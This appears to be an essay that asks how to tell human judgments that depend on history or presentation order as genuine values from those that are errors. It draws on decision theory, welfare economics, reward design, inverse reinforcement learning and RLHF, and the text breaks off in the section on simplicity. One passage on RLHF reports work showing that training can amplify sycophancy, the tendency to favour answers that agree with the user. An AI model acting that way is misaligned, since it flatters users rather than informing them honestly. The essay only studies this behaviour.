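# Telling Path-Dependent Values from Path-Dependent Errors in Human Judgments

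## What it means for a judgment to depend on the path

A judgment is path-dependent when it varies with what came before an outcome, even though the outcome is the same. People often ask whether a court heard both sides, whether a rich man earned his money or found it, or whether a patient waited her turn. They may also mark the same essay differently depending on which essay they read before it. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have long argued over which of these dependences express something people care about and which are errors. The question now matters in practice to computer scientists, because many AI systems learn what to aim for from human choices and ratings, and a rating alone does not show why the rater gave it.

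Suppose a city official invites a woman to explain her building plans, listens, and then refuses her a permit. She accepts the result, but she would have rejected the same refusal as unjust if it had come by post with no hearing. (This example is simplified, since real applicants also care a great deal about getting the permit.) Now suppose a jury at a music contest scores a performance higher late in the programme than it would have scored the same performance early on. Bruine de Bruin's 2005 paper *Save the last dance for me* reported that ratings rose with position in this way at the Eurovision Song Contest and in figure skating.

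Let $v(x, p)$ be the verdict on outcome $x$ after path $p$. In both cases, $v(x, p) \neq v(x, p')$ for two paths that lead to the same outcome, so the cases have the same form. Yet most people would call the applicant's reaction a value and the jury's an error. The applicant can explain that the hearing gave her a chance to correct the file and some respect. A juror who learned that a late slot had raised the score would probably be embarrassed.

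### Event history and presentation order

The word "order" covers two things in these examples. Event history is how and in what order things happened in the case being judged. Presentation order is the order in which the judge learns about a case or considers several cases. The hearing is part of the permit's event history, while the running order of a contest is a presentation order.

The order in which events happen is easy to confuse with the order in which someone learns of them, because the two are the same for an eyewitness. They can differ for someone reading a case file, since a clerk can put the letter of refusal on top of the transcript of the hearing that came before it. Contest organisers could also make them differ by filming every performance and shuffling the recordings for each juror.

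Many cases don't fit the rule that dependence on event history reflects values and dependence on presentation order reflects errors, although the permit and the jury do.

| | A dependence one could stand by | A dependence that looks like an error |
|---|---|---|
| **Event history** | Shoppers object when someone cuts into a queue | A firm completes a bridge nobody needs because it has already paid for half |
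| **Presentation order** | A reader learns something from one case and judges the next one differently | A jury scores a performance higher because it comes late |

Order of arrival is one kind of event history that can matter morally. John and Millum (2020), in *First Come, First Served?*, imagine a shopper with a full cart, who needs five minutes at the checkout, and behind him a shopper with two items, who needs one. If the full cart goes first, the two finish after five and six minutes. If the two items go first, they finish after six minutes and one. Cutting in would save four minutes overall, but most people would still be outraged by it. Yet people do not seem to feel wronged when the shopper with two items uses an express lane, even though that lane takes staff away from everyone with a full cart. John and Millum conclude that waiting has no moral significance in itself. Where a reasonably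 just queue already exists, people owe it to one another to follow its rules, and the line-cutter breaks that duty. This also explains why the first person to arrive at a bus stop expects to board first in most of Britain, while the same expectation would baffle people in many parts of the United States.

For presentation order, the usual benchmark is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. For a hypothesis $H$ and two pieces of evidence,

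$$P(H \mid e_1, e_2) = \frac{P(e_1, e_2 \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(e_1, e_2)}$$

and swapping $e_1$ and $e_2$ changes nothing on the right-hand side. So two people who start from the same belief and receive the same evidence in opposite orders should end up agreeing. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, calls this order independence and observes that research on how people revise beliefs over time has largely concentrated on it.

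Some order effects are legitimate under Bayes' rule. Someone who has seen only $e_1$ should often hold a different belief from someone who has seen only $e_2$, so if a researcher asks for a verdict after each item, the differences may reflect only learning. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, call these updating effects, and reserve "genuine ordering effects" for differences that remain after everyone has seen all the evidence. They argue that an updating effect alone is no reason to think a judgment unreliable. Sometimes the order itself is also evidence. For example, a child who sees her mother laugh and then scowl learns something different from a child who sees the scowl first.

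Jurors may also learn how good the field is as the evening goes on, which would give them reason to go back and adjust the early marks. If the organisers drew the running order by lot, a late slot is no evidence about how well someone played.

### Three meanings of "error"

To call the jury's score an error can mean at least three things, and which one a writer has in mind makes a difference.

A judgment that depends on the path may rest on a false belief or a lapse of memory. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a person who compares two routes to the same destination so that a self-driving car can learn from her answer. The quick route runs along a cliff edge, and the slow one stays far away from it. She prefers the quick route because she assumes the trained car will drive perfectly. If it doesn't, it may go over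 the edge. Her error would then be a wrong forecast, since she wanted to arrive safely all along. In a study, Dandekar and colleagues shifted participants' preferences by priming their beliefs about what the trained agent could do.

Fading memory of early performances may explain part of the order effect in the contest jury's scores, but it can't explain all of it. *Save the last dance for me* reports similar effects at Eurovision whether judges scored each act right after it or waited until the end.

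"Error" can also mean a judgment that the person would reject on reflection. In *Models in Decision Theory and Economics*, the economist Itzhak Gilboa treats rationality as a kind of robustness, where a decision is rational for someone who looks at an analysis of it, does not feel bad about it, and keeps it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) based an experiment on a similar idea in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. Subjects first picked the principles they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then chose among lotteries, and could then reconsider wherever their choices and principles conflicted. Many revised their choices to fit the principles.

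"Error" can also mean a judgment that no good reason supports, whatever the person thinks of it. Gilboa's related notion of "objective" rationality likewise does not depend on one person's comfort with a decision. Writers often conflate this meaning with disowning. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of the experimental literature, counts a moral judgment as reliable if it responds only to factors "that we endorse as morally relevant", and lists the order of dilemmas among the putatively irrelevant factors. This "we" could be the people who made the judgment or people with good arguments, and the difference matters only if the two groups disagree.

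These meanings of error can lead to different verdicts on the same case. John and Millum imagine that the US government announces a scarce supply of Tamiflu, a flu drug, ahead of an epidemic, and gives a commission until the end of the week to decide who gets it. Frightened people start to queue on Monday. Suppose the commission settles on a lottery, and a man who has queued all week loses to someone who stayed at home. He says he has been wronged. He has no false beliefs, since he knows that nobody promised to go by order of arrival. He hears the argument that waiting alone gives no claim, thinks it over, and stands by his complaint. He has therefore made no error on either the false-belief meaning or the disowning meaning. John and Millum would still call his claim unfounded, because they think queuing alone creates no entitlement unless a rule or custom says it does.

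Their argument is plausible, but it is a moral argument, and someone who rejects it will classify the man's complaint as a value rather than an error. More information about the man would not resolve the disagreement. The same problem arises with lotteries. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) discusses the possibility that people who violate an axiom of rational choice consider the violation rational and keep it on purpose, in which case the axiom may be wrong.

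### States, histories and rewards

Computer scientists who want a machine to act on human values often write those values down as a reward function. A state $s$ describes the situation at one moment. An action $a$ is something the agent can do there, and a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The history up to time $t$ is the full record, $h_t = (s_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, s_t)$. A reward function $R(s, a)$ assigns a number to an action in a state, and the worth of a whole course of events is the sum

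$$U = \sum_{t} R(s_t, a_t),$$

often with a discount on later rewards.

Nothing in $R(s, a)$ refers to $h_t$. Researchers call such a reward function Markov, and Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that there are tasks no Markov reward function can express. One of their examples has two states and two actions, which one can picture as two rooms, each with a red and a blue button. The agent passes through each room once and has to press a different colour in each. Suppose that both correct sequences earn the highest possible total, $M$:

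$$R(1, \text{red}) + R(2, \text{blue}) = M, \qquad R(1, \text{blue}) + R(2, \text{red}) = M.$$

Adding the two equations and regrouping the terms shows that the total for pressing red twice and the total for pressing blue twice sum to $2M$. Neither total can exceed $M$, so both equal $M$, and the agent has no incentive to avoid pressing the same colour twice. Whether blue is right in the second room depends on what happened in the first room, which is not an input to the reward function.

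The permit case works the same way. If the state is "application pending" and the action is "refuse", $R$ assigns the refusal one number, whether or not there was a hearing. A designer could add a bonus for holding a hearing, but that bonus would be the same whether the city then granted or refused the permit, and the applicant's complaint is specifically about a refusal without a hearing. The cleaner repair is to include the relevant history in the state. "Pending, heard" and "pending, not heard" become two states, and $R$ can treat a refusal differently in each. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that without careful work of this kind, reward functions cannot easily express even the desire to keep a promise.

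Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) apply this to fairness in *Remembering to Be Fair*. In their example, two countries share 80,000 vaccine doses. Under one plan, country A receives 20,000 a month for two months, and then country B does. Under the other, each receives 10,000 a month for four months. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses, but halfway through the first, A has all of its doses and B has none. A fairness score that distinguishes the plans must take the history as input and apply at points along the way as well as at the end. Once the designer adds a suitable memory to the state, such as a running total for each country, standard learning methods can handle the problem again.

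The memory can be partial. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes a finite-state device that tracks selected facts about the past, so it can give different rewards for the same step after different histories. However, it cannot keep an unlimited count of how often something has happened. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) keeps the memory bounded by giving older events less weight.

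However, somebody has to choose which parts of history to include in the state, and the mathematics provides no basis for that choice. If the state includes position in the running order, $R$ can represent the jury's preference for late performances as easily as the applicant's wish for a hearing.

### What a system learns from path-dependent judgments

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning computes a policy from a given reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces two motives for IRL to a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell: to model how people and animals learn, and to give a machine a reward function that lets it behave well in some domain.

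The inference needs an assumption about how well people pursue what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) notes that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the human is approximately optimal. A common version makes the probability of a choice $c$ proportional to $\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)])$, where a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. This allows for random mistakes but not for a consistent bias. Given contest scores and the running order, such a method would infer that juries value lateness. Without the running order, it would attribute some of the bonus for playing late to the acts themselves.

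In an interview for *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018), Owain Evans, who has researched the problem, gave the everyday example of someone who promises to clean the house but goes to a party after a last-minute invitation. The person may be biased or may value living for the moment, and the behaviour is the same either way. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that even a preference for simpler explanations does not remove this kind of ambiguity.

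A system that acts on its guess can do harm by guessing wrong either way. If its designers treat all dependence on history as noise, it will ignore things people care about. In the vaccine example from Alamdari and colleagues, the economical plan supplies one country first, so a scheduler whose reward covers only cost and final shares would choose it. A permit office run the same way would stop holding hearings, because they take time and don't change the final decision.

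If the designers treat every dependence on the path as part of people's values, the system will entrench mistakes. The main worry is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widespread method for training chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot then trains to score well with that model. Random slips tend to average out over many comparisons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, show that a persistent shift in one direction need not average out, because the reward model fits the shifted average. Their paper is about stress among raters, and on that subject it offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no results yet. Training the chatbot can then enlarge the bias. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive conditions under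 which this happens for one bias, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user.

Presentation order affects reward models too. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every model tested favoured some answer positions over others, with deviations of 2 to 28%, although this does not establish that human raters were the source. In principle, this kind of order effect is fairly simple to correct by showing the answers in every order and averaging the scores. But averaging scores for permit refusals with and without a hearing would erase the difference the applicant was complaining about.

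## Philosophical and economic criteria for when history should count

Economists met this problem in the 1960s, in an argument about lotteries. John Harsanyi had proved a theorem in 1955 about a planner who ranks policies with uncertain results. If the planner and everyone affected obey the axioms of expected utility theory, and the planner is indifferent between two policies whenever everyone affected is, then the planner must rank policies by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Peter Diamond objected in a 1967 comment. If a planner has one indivisible good and two people would benefit from it equally, Harsanyi's sum with equal weights is the same whether the planner gives the good to either person or tosses a coin. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gave both people "a fair shake".

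The coin changes how the winner is chosen but not what anyone ends up with, so Diamond's planner is path-dependent in much the same way as the permit applicant.

### Why the coin breaks an axiom

Mark Machina told the best-known version of the story in a 1989 survey of decision theory. A mother has a single treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it and would much rather give it to one than to neither. But she would rather toss a fair coin for it than give it to either child directly.

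This looks harmless, but it violates the independence axiom, one of the foundations of expected utility theory. Suppose someone is indifferent between two prizes. Under independence, she should also be indifferent between a lottery that contains one of them and the same lottery with the other put in its place. Write $A$ for "Abigail gets the treat" and $B$ for "Benjamin gets the treat". Then

$$A \sim B \quad\Rightarrow\quad \tfrac12 A + \tfrac12 B \;\sim\; \tfrac12 B + \tfrac12 B = B.$$

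The lottery $\tfrac12 A + \tfrac12 B$ is the coin toss. Replacing $A$ with $B$ in it gives a lottery that Benjamin always wins, which is the same as giving him the treat. So the mother should be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving Benjamin the treat, but she isn't.

Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020), in *When Fair Isn’t Fair*, make the same point with probabilities. If $p$ is Abigail's chance of getting the treat, expected utility is

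$$p\,u(A) + (1-p)\,u(B),$$

which is a straight line in $p$. It can slope up, slope down or stay flat, but it can't peak in the middle. Anyone who strictly prefers a fifty-fifty chance to both certainties is therefore not maximising expected utility, at least over outcomes described this way.

The conflict also arises with goods that can be divided, such as money. In *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, Fudenberg and Levine (2010) consider someone who divides money between herself and another person. She likes 8 for herself and 5 for the other person at least as much as 7 each. However, if a coin flip will decide between one of these splits and 1,000 for her with nothing for the other person, she prefers the split to be 7 each. This seems decent, since the other person may well get nothing and ought to do well if the coin falls the other way. But it violates independence, because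 the chance of the 1,000 outcome is the same in both lotteries and so shouldn't affect how she ranks the two splits.

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* (2025), set out Diamond's case twice, once by who ends up with the good and once by the chances each person had. Applied to the two children, the two descriptions look like this:

| | Heads | Tails | Abigail's chance | Benjamin's chance |
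|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Abigail | Abigail gets it | Abigail gets it | 1 | 0 |
| Give it to Benjamin | Benjamin gets it | Benjamin gets it | 0 | 1 |
| Toss for it | Abigail gets it | Benjamin gets it | ½ | ½ |

The mother is equally happy with every entry in the heads and tails columns, so only the columns of chances can give her a reason to prefer one row to another. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that it is rational, but not required, to care about these chances. On their account, chances can have diminishing marginal value, as money does. If a 50% chance of the treat is worth, say, 0.6 of a treat to each child, then the coin toss provides 1.2 treats' worth of value, while handing the treat to one child provides only 1.

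### Benjamin asks for a second toss

In Machina's story, Benjamin gets his mother to confirm in writing, before the toss, that she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat. When he loses, he produces the signed statement and demands another toss. She tells him he had his chance and gives the treat to Abigail.

Benjamin has a serious argument, which rests on a principle that decision theorists call consequentialism (not the moral theory of the same name). Under this principle, what someone should choose at any moment depends only on what can still happen. The mother can still give the treat to Abigail, give it to Benjamin or toss a coin for it, as before. So if tossing was best then, it should be best now.

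A mother who cared only about current chances would have to agree with him. Andreoni and colleagues describe such a planner, who wants to equalize people's expected utilities at each moment. This planner might score each option by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is Abigail's chance of getting the treat. The score is highest when $p = \tfrac12$. Once Abigail has won the toss, $p$ is 1 and the score is 0, and another toss would bring it back to $\tfrac14$. The same would be true after every toss, so nobody would ever get the treat. Machina's mother avoids this because she still counts the risks her children have already run.

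Trautmann and Wakker (2010), in *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*, show that the problem is general. Anyone who cares about the fairness of a process, beyond the fairness of its results, has to give up either consequentialism or dynamic consistency (carrying out the plan one preferred at the start). They think Machina's solution of giving up consequentialism is reasonable. In their example, a random device awards a whole pie either to a woman or to a passive partner, and she can accept the result or leave both of them with nothing. When the pie goes to her partner, she accepts because she had an equal chance of getting it.

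Bradley and Stefánsson use arithmetic to explain why the second toss is wrong if the first was right. If the mother tosses again only when Benjamin loses, he wins half the time on the first toss and half of the remaining half on the second. His overall chance is then ¾ and Abigail's is ¼, so the second toss spoils the equality that the first one created. This doesn't quite cover a mother who would toss again whoever lost, since that would keep the chances equal. Another explanation they mention, that the winner of the toss now owns the treat and the loser no longer has any claim to it, covers both mothers.

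A harder case arises when overriding the result of the toss would bring some benefit. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine three people, R, B and G. The decision maker can give a good to R, or toss a coin between B and G, which slightly reduces what the winner gets. She prefers the coin toss because it spreads the chances more evenly. If B wins, she could still give the good to R, who would enjoy slightly more of it than B would. If past chances no longer matter, she should do that. And if she can foresee that she will, she has no reason to toss the coin.

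Bradley and Stefánsson reply that having a real chance benefited both B and G, and that overriding the coin would take this benefit away, since neither would ever have had a real chance. This is persuasive if one values chances for their own sake, but it probably won't persuade someone who thinks a losing ticket is worth nothing after the draw. People often even out the odds again once they know more, as Andreoni and colleagues found in an experiment with lottery tickets. Decision theory alone can't settle whether they are wrong to do so.

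### Writing the history into the outcome

The mother can keep both her coin and the independence axiom if she describes the outcomes more fully. Let $A_t$ be "Abigail gets the treat by a fair toss" and $A_d$ be "Abigail gets the treat because her mother decided so", with $B_t$ and $B_d$ for Benjamin. Suppose her utilities are

$$u(A_t) = u(B_t) = 1, \qquad u(A_d) = u(B_d) = 0.9.$$

The toss then has an expected utility of $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 1$, and handing the treat over has a utility of 0.9, so she maximises expected utility by preferring the toss. The earlier derivation fails because replacing $A_t$ with $B_t$ now gives "Benjamin gets the treat by a fair toss", which is not the same as simply giving it to him. Her refusal to toss again also makes sense if she assigns a lower utility, say 0.8, to any outcome in which she has gone back on a toss.

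Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argued that people's preferences can depend on the process of choice, including who does the choosing. He distinguished culmination outcomes, which are final states alone, from comprehensive outcomes, which also include how those states came about. In his example, a guest at a garden party spots the most comfortable chair. She would be delighted if the host led her to it, but she won't rush over and take it. The culmination outcome would be the same either way, since she would end up in the chair, but the comprehensive outcomes would differ because in one of them she would have grabbed the best seat.

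Sen had used a similar case in his 1993 paper *Internal Consistency of Choice*. A polite diner leaves the last apple in the bowl but takes one if there are two. An economist who records only "apple" and "no apple" will think the diner has contradicted herself, because removing an apple she wasn't going to eat changes whether she takes the other. If the economist records "takes the last apple" as a separate outcome, the contradiction disappears. Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without knowing something about what the chooser is trying to do. Philosophers similarly include the order of events in their description of a life when they ask whether a life that gets better is preferable to one with the same good years in reverse.

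This raises a technical difficulty, because expected utility theory requires a ranking of every lottery over the outcomes, including the one that yields $B_t$ for certain. But Benjamin can't be certain to win by a fifty-fifty toss. The mother might be able to say how she would rank this impossible prospect, but no choice of hers could reveal that ranking.

The more serious difficulty is that redescription can rescue anything. Take any series of choices, however erratic, and number the occasions $1, 2, 3, \dots$. Describe the outcome of picking $x$ on occasion $i$ as "$x$ on occasion $i$", and set

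$$u(x, i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the person chose } x \text{ on occasion } i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Every choice now maximises $u$. A woman who takes tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea is consistent, because juice when the alternative was tea is a different outcome from juice when the alternative was coffee. The contest jury is consistent too, since "a good performance that came late" is a different outcome from "a good performance that came early". If the description of an outcome may include any fact about its history, the axioms don't exclude any behaviour, and nobody can use them to find a mistake.

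### Broome's test

John Broome, an economist turned philosopher, proposed in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods* that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Without such a difference, the chooser has to be indifferent between them, and an observer should treat them as one outcome.

His example is a man called Maurice, who has three ways to spend a holiday. Offered mountaineering or Rome, Maurice picks Rome, because mountains frighten him. Offered Rome or staying at home, he picks home, because sightseeing bores him. But offered home or mountaineering, he picks mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have been climbing. These preferences go round in a circle. Maurice could reply that there are really two ways of staying at home, one of which is cowardly, and then the circle disappears:

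$$\text{home (Rome refused)} \succ \text{Rome} \succ \text{mountaineering} \succ \text{home (mountains refused)}.$$

On Broome's test, this reply works, and Maurice is consistent, if the cowardice of turning down the mountains makes a holiday at home worse, or at least gives him a reason to like it less. If it makes no difference that could matter, he has to be indifferent between the two ways of staying at home, and his preferences are irrational.

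The test gives sensible results in the cases so far. The mother may distinguish a treat won by a toss from a treat handed out, because giving both children a chance is fair, and fairness is a reason to prefer one outcome to another. Broome had defended this answer to Diamond in the 1980s. The applicant may distinguish a refusal after a hearing from a refusal without one. The jury must treat a late performance the same as an identical early one, because the slot in the programme doesn't make the music any better.

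One objection to Broome's test is that it presupposes a theory of value. People wanted consistency axioms partly because they could apply them without taking sides on what matters. An observer who uses Broome's test must already know that fairness is a reason for preferring an outcome and that lateness isn't. The observer can then use the axioms to find inconsistencies, but by then has mostly separated values from errors by other means.

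In *Can a Humean Be Moderate?* (1993), Broome turned this apparent flaw into an argument against philosophers who hold that reason requires only that a person's preferences be consistent with one another. Without some limit on which outcomes count as different, consistency requires nothing, and any suitable limit is itself a claim about which preferences are reasonable. So these philosophers must either drop the consistency requirement or accept that reason requires more than consistency.

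I think the objection is right about what the test presupposes, but it often matters less than it seems, because the test needs much less than a complete theory of value.

An observer needs only a view on the particular difference, and hardly anyone thinks the colour of an envelope makes the letter inside better or worse. The objection has more force in disputed cases. Broome's test can't settle whether the man who queued all week for Tamiflu has a fair complaint, because he disagrees with John and Millum about exactly what the test takes as given.

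One could instead let the chooser decide, counting two outcomes as different whenever a well-informed person cares about the difference. This corresponds to treating an error as something a person would disown, whereas Broome's version treats it as something no good reason supports. This option also has a drawback, because a juror who sincerely likes late performances for being late, and still likes them after learning about the effect, would have made no mistake.

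### Choices that change with the conditions

Economists who advise governments have mostly wanted a method that leans less on philosophy. B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel offered one in their 2009 paper *Beyond Revealed Preference*. They describe a choice situation as a pair $(X, d)$. The set $X$ contains the available options, and $d$ is an ancillary condition, a feature of the situation that may affect what people choose but that the analyst regards as irrelevant to how good the options are. Examples are the order of the options on a page, or which of them a person gets by doing nothing. If $C(X, d)$ is what the person chooses, then

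$$x \,P^*\, y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad y \notin C(X,d) \text{ for every } (X,d) \text{ in which both } x \text{ and } y \text{ are available.}$$

Under this rule, $x$ is better than $y$ for this person only if she never chooses $y$ when she could have $x$. If her choices conflict, the rule does not rank the two.

Suppose a juror hears musicians two at a time and picks a winner, and the ancillary condition is who plays first.

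| Pair | Winner when the first-named plays first | Winner when the first-named plays last |
|---|---|---|
| Violinist and pianist | Pianist | Violinist |
| Violinist and cellist | Violinist | Violinist |
| Pianist and cellist | Pianist | Pianist |

The juror never picks the cellist, so both the violinist and the pianist rank above the cellist. Between the violinist and the pianist, whoever plays last wins, so the rule leaves those two unranked. Bernheim and Rangel's method therefore yields a partial ranking that holds in any playing order, without first requiring an explanation of why order affects the juror's choices.

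The relation $P^*$ also has no cycles, provided the person chooses something from every set of options. If $x$ beat $y$, $y$ beat $z$ and $z$ beat $x$, she could never choose anything from the set $\{x, y, z\}$. But the ranking may be very incomplete, and someone whose every choice depends on order has no ranking at all.

Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow the analyst to discard some choices on the basis of outside evidence. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left, step off the kerb and get hit by a car coming from the right. Nobody concludes that these visitors wanted to be hit. Psychology can explain the mistake well, since they didn't notice the traffic, so an analyst can discard the choice. Discarding choices can only add rankings, because the rule for ranking $x$ above $y$ requires that $y$ is *never* chosen over $x$, and fewer choices leave fewer exceptions.

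In the contest, suppose the juror's notes show that she confused the violinist with someone else on the evening the violinist played first. The analyst drops that result, and the violinist now ranks above the pianist. If the notes instead show that she always forgets most of the first performance, every result in the table is suspect, and discarding them all leaves no ranking. The organisers would then need new evidence, perhaps from letting her replay both recordings before she decides.

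The method works only after someone has decided what counts as an ancillary condition. Before any toss, Machina's mother chooses to toss rather than give Abigail the treat. After a toss that Abigail has won, she chooses to give Abigail the treat rather than toss again. If the analyst treats the earlier toss as an ancillary condition, her choices conflict, and the method yields no ranking between tossing and giving. If the analyst makes the earlier toss part of the options, she has a clear ranking in each case. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that the analyst has to make this distinction, but their rule doesn't help to make it. Broome tried to make the same distinction.

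### Frames, and the people who ignore them

Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein developed a similar approach in *(A, f): Choice with Frames* (2008). $A$ is the set of options and $f$ is a frame, meaning information that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. They collect everything a person chooses from $A$ under at least one frame, and ask when the result looks like the behaviour of someone with ordinary preferences.

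Choices that depend on the order of the options can sometimes fit a consistent set of preferences, and that can be misleading. Suppose a woman goes down a list of flats and rents the first acceptable one, or the last on the list if none is acceptable. Flats $a$ and $b$ are acceptable, and $c$ and $d$ aren't. If both $a$ and $b$ are on the list, she takes whichever comes first. If neither is, she takes whichever of $c$ and $d$ comes last. Someone who was indifferent between $a$ and $b$, and liked both more than $c$ and $d$, could make the same choices. But the woman may like $a$ far more than $b$, and take $b$ only because she reaches it first and stops looking.

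The two economists later argued, in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets* (2012), that an analyst should state how frames distort choices and then work backwards. For example, if a late slot can lift a performer by one place at most, a performer who played last and came third deserved third or fourth place. The conclusion depends on having a correct theory of the distortion, which cannot come from the scores themselves.

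Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck, in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2020), start from the people whose choices the frame doesn't affect. Suppose a canteen puts cake before fruit on some days and after it on others, and 70% of diners take cake when it comes first but only 40% when it comes last. If the two groups of diners are alike, and nobody takes cake only when it comes last, then the 40% who take cake when it comes last would take it in either order. The 30% who take fruit even when cake comes first would also choose the same in either order. The remaining 30% take whatever comes first.

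Goldin and Reck assume that people who choose the same thing under both frames are choosing what they prefer. Among these consistent diners, the share who prefer cake is

$$\frac{0.40}{0.40 + 0.30} \approx 57\%.$$

The others' choices don't reveal what they prefer. The share of the whole canteen that prefers cake could be anywhere from 40%, if all of them prefer fruit, to 70%, if all of them prefer cake. To get a single number, the analyst has to assume something about how the two groups' tastes compare. The simplest assumption is that they are the same on average, perhaps after adjusting for things like age and income. That may be false, since people with strong tastes are presumably less likely to take whatever comes first.

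This method is useful for canteens, but it would give badly wrong results for permits. Suppose an analyst treated the hearing as a frame. Applicants who reacted to a refusal the same way with or without a hearing would count as consistent, and the analyst would take their reactions as the best evidence of what applicants want. Everyone who cared about being heard would count as inconsistent. Goldin and Reck's calculation would then estimate the whole group's values from the people who didn't care about being heard.

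### The inner rational agent

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this way of thinking in a 2016 paper, *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*. They argue that behavioural welfare economists picture each person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. In this picture, the inner agent has stable preferences that don't depend on context, but the shell distorts them when the person chooses. The economist's job is to "purify" the choices by removing the distortions. Infante and his co-authors object that psychologists have found no such inner agent, and that economists haven't explained the mental process by which it would form its preferences.

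They also describe a cafeteria where a diner called Joe takes cake if the cake is prominent and fruit if the fruit is. The standard diagnosis is that Joe makes a mistake in one of the two cases, and they ask which. They imagine SuperReasoner, who resembles Joe but has perfect information, attention and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what cake tastes like and what it does to his health. He might still feel more like having cake when it is in front of him, without any flaw in his reasoning. If so, removing Joe's errors wouldn't reveal a hidden preference for cake or for fruit, because he may not have one.

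This argument is strong against anyone who infers an error from inconsistency alone, but weaker where there is independent evidence of a misunderstanding. For example, we can know that the pedestrian in London didn't see the car without assuming that he has an inner rational agent.

Bernheim emphasizes this distinction in his replies, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016) and *In Defense of Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2021). He says that his approach doesn't need hidden preferences. People may well construct their judgments on the spot, and weigh the same considerations differently in different settings. He counts a choice as a mistake only if the person has misunderstood the options or their consequences. Analysts can test for that directly, for instance by asking diners what they think is on the counter. When people understand their options and still choose differently in different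 conditions, he accepts that their choices leave the matter open instead of guessing what they really want, and $P^*$ gives no ranking.

This answers the criticism as it applies to Bernheim and Rangel's rule. It helps less with Goldin and Reck's estimate of what the whole canteen prefers, which assumes that diners who follow the order also have an underlying preference for cake or fruit. If some of them are like SuperReasoner and have no such preference, the estimate has no correct value.

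Bernheim's reply also shows how much he and Broome disagree. Suppose a juror fully understands how a late slot affects scores, remembers every performance perfectly, and still gives higher marks to whoever plays last. She hasn't misunderstood anything, so Bernheim has no grounds for discarding her scores and would leave the performers unranked wherever the order changed her verdict. Broome would say she is making a mistake, since a late slot is no reason to prefer a performance.

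## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors

Broome and Bernheim both need to know something besides what a person chose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer can't work out from behaviour alone which choices were mistakes, even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

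### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$. The reward function $R$ represents what she wants. The planner $p$ turns those wants into actions, and includes her intelligence, biases and lapses of attention. Together they produce her policy, $p(R) = \pi$. The observer knows $\pi$ completely but sees neither $p$ nor $R$, and has to infer a pair that is compatible with $\pi$, meaning one that would have produced it.

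Their first theorem is that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R) = \pi$. The proof takes two lines:

1. Let $p$ be the planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives.
2. Then $p(R) = \pi$, whatever $R$ is.

Behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function. A man who spends his life nursing the sick may have wanted them to suffer, if his planner is bad enough. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial and compare the result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without some extra assumption.

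Every policy has at least three compatible pairs that are clearly implausible. Let $R_\pi$ be the reward function that gives 1 for doing what $\pi$ prescribes and 0 for anything else. Let $p_g$ be the greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and let $-p_g$ be the planner that takes the action with the lowest.

| Pair | The person it describes |
|---|---|
| $(p_\pi, 0)$ | Wants nothing, and follows $\pi$ regardless |
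| $(p_g, R_\pi)$ | Wants only to do exactly what she does, and always succeeds |
| $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ | Wants to do anything except what she does, and always fails |

Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate.

The policies in this setting depend only on the current state, but Armstrong and Mindermann note in a footnote that the state can encode the whole history. The theorem therefore also covers path-dependent judgments.

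### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tried the same approach here. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing being measured.

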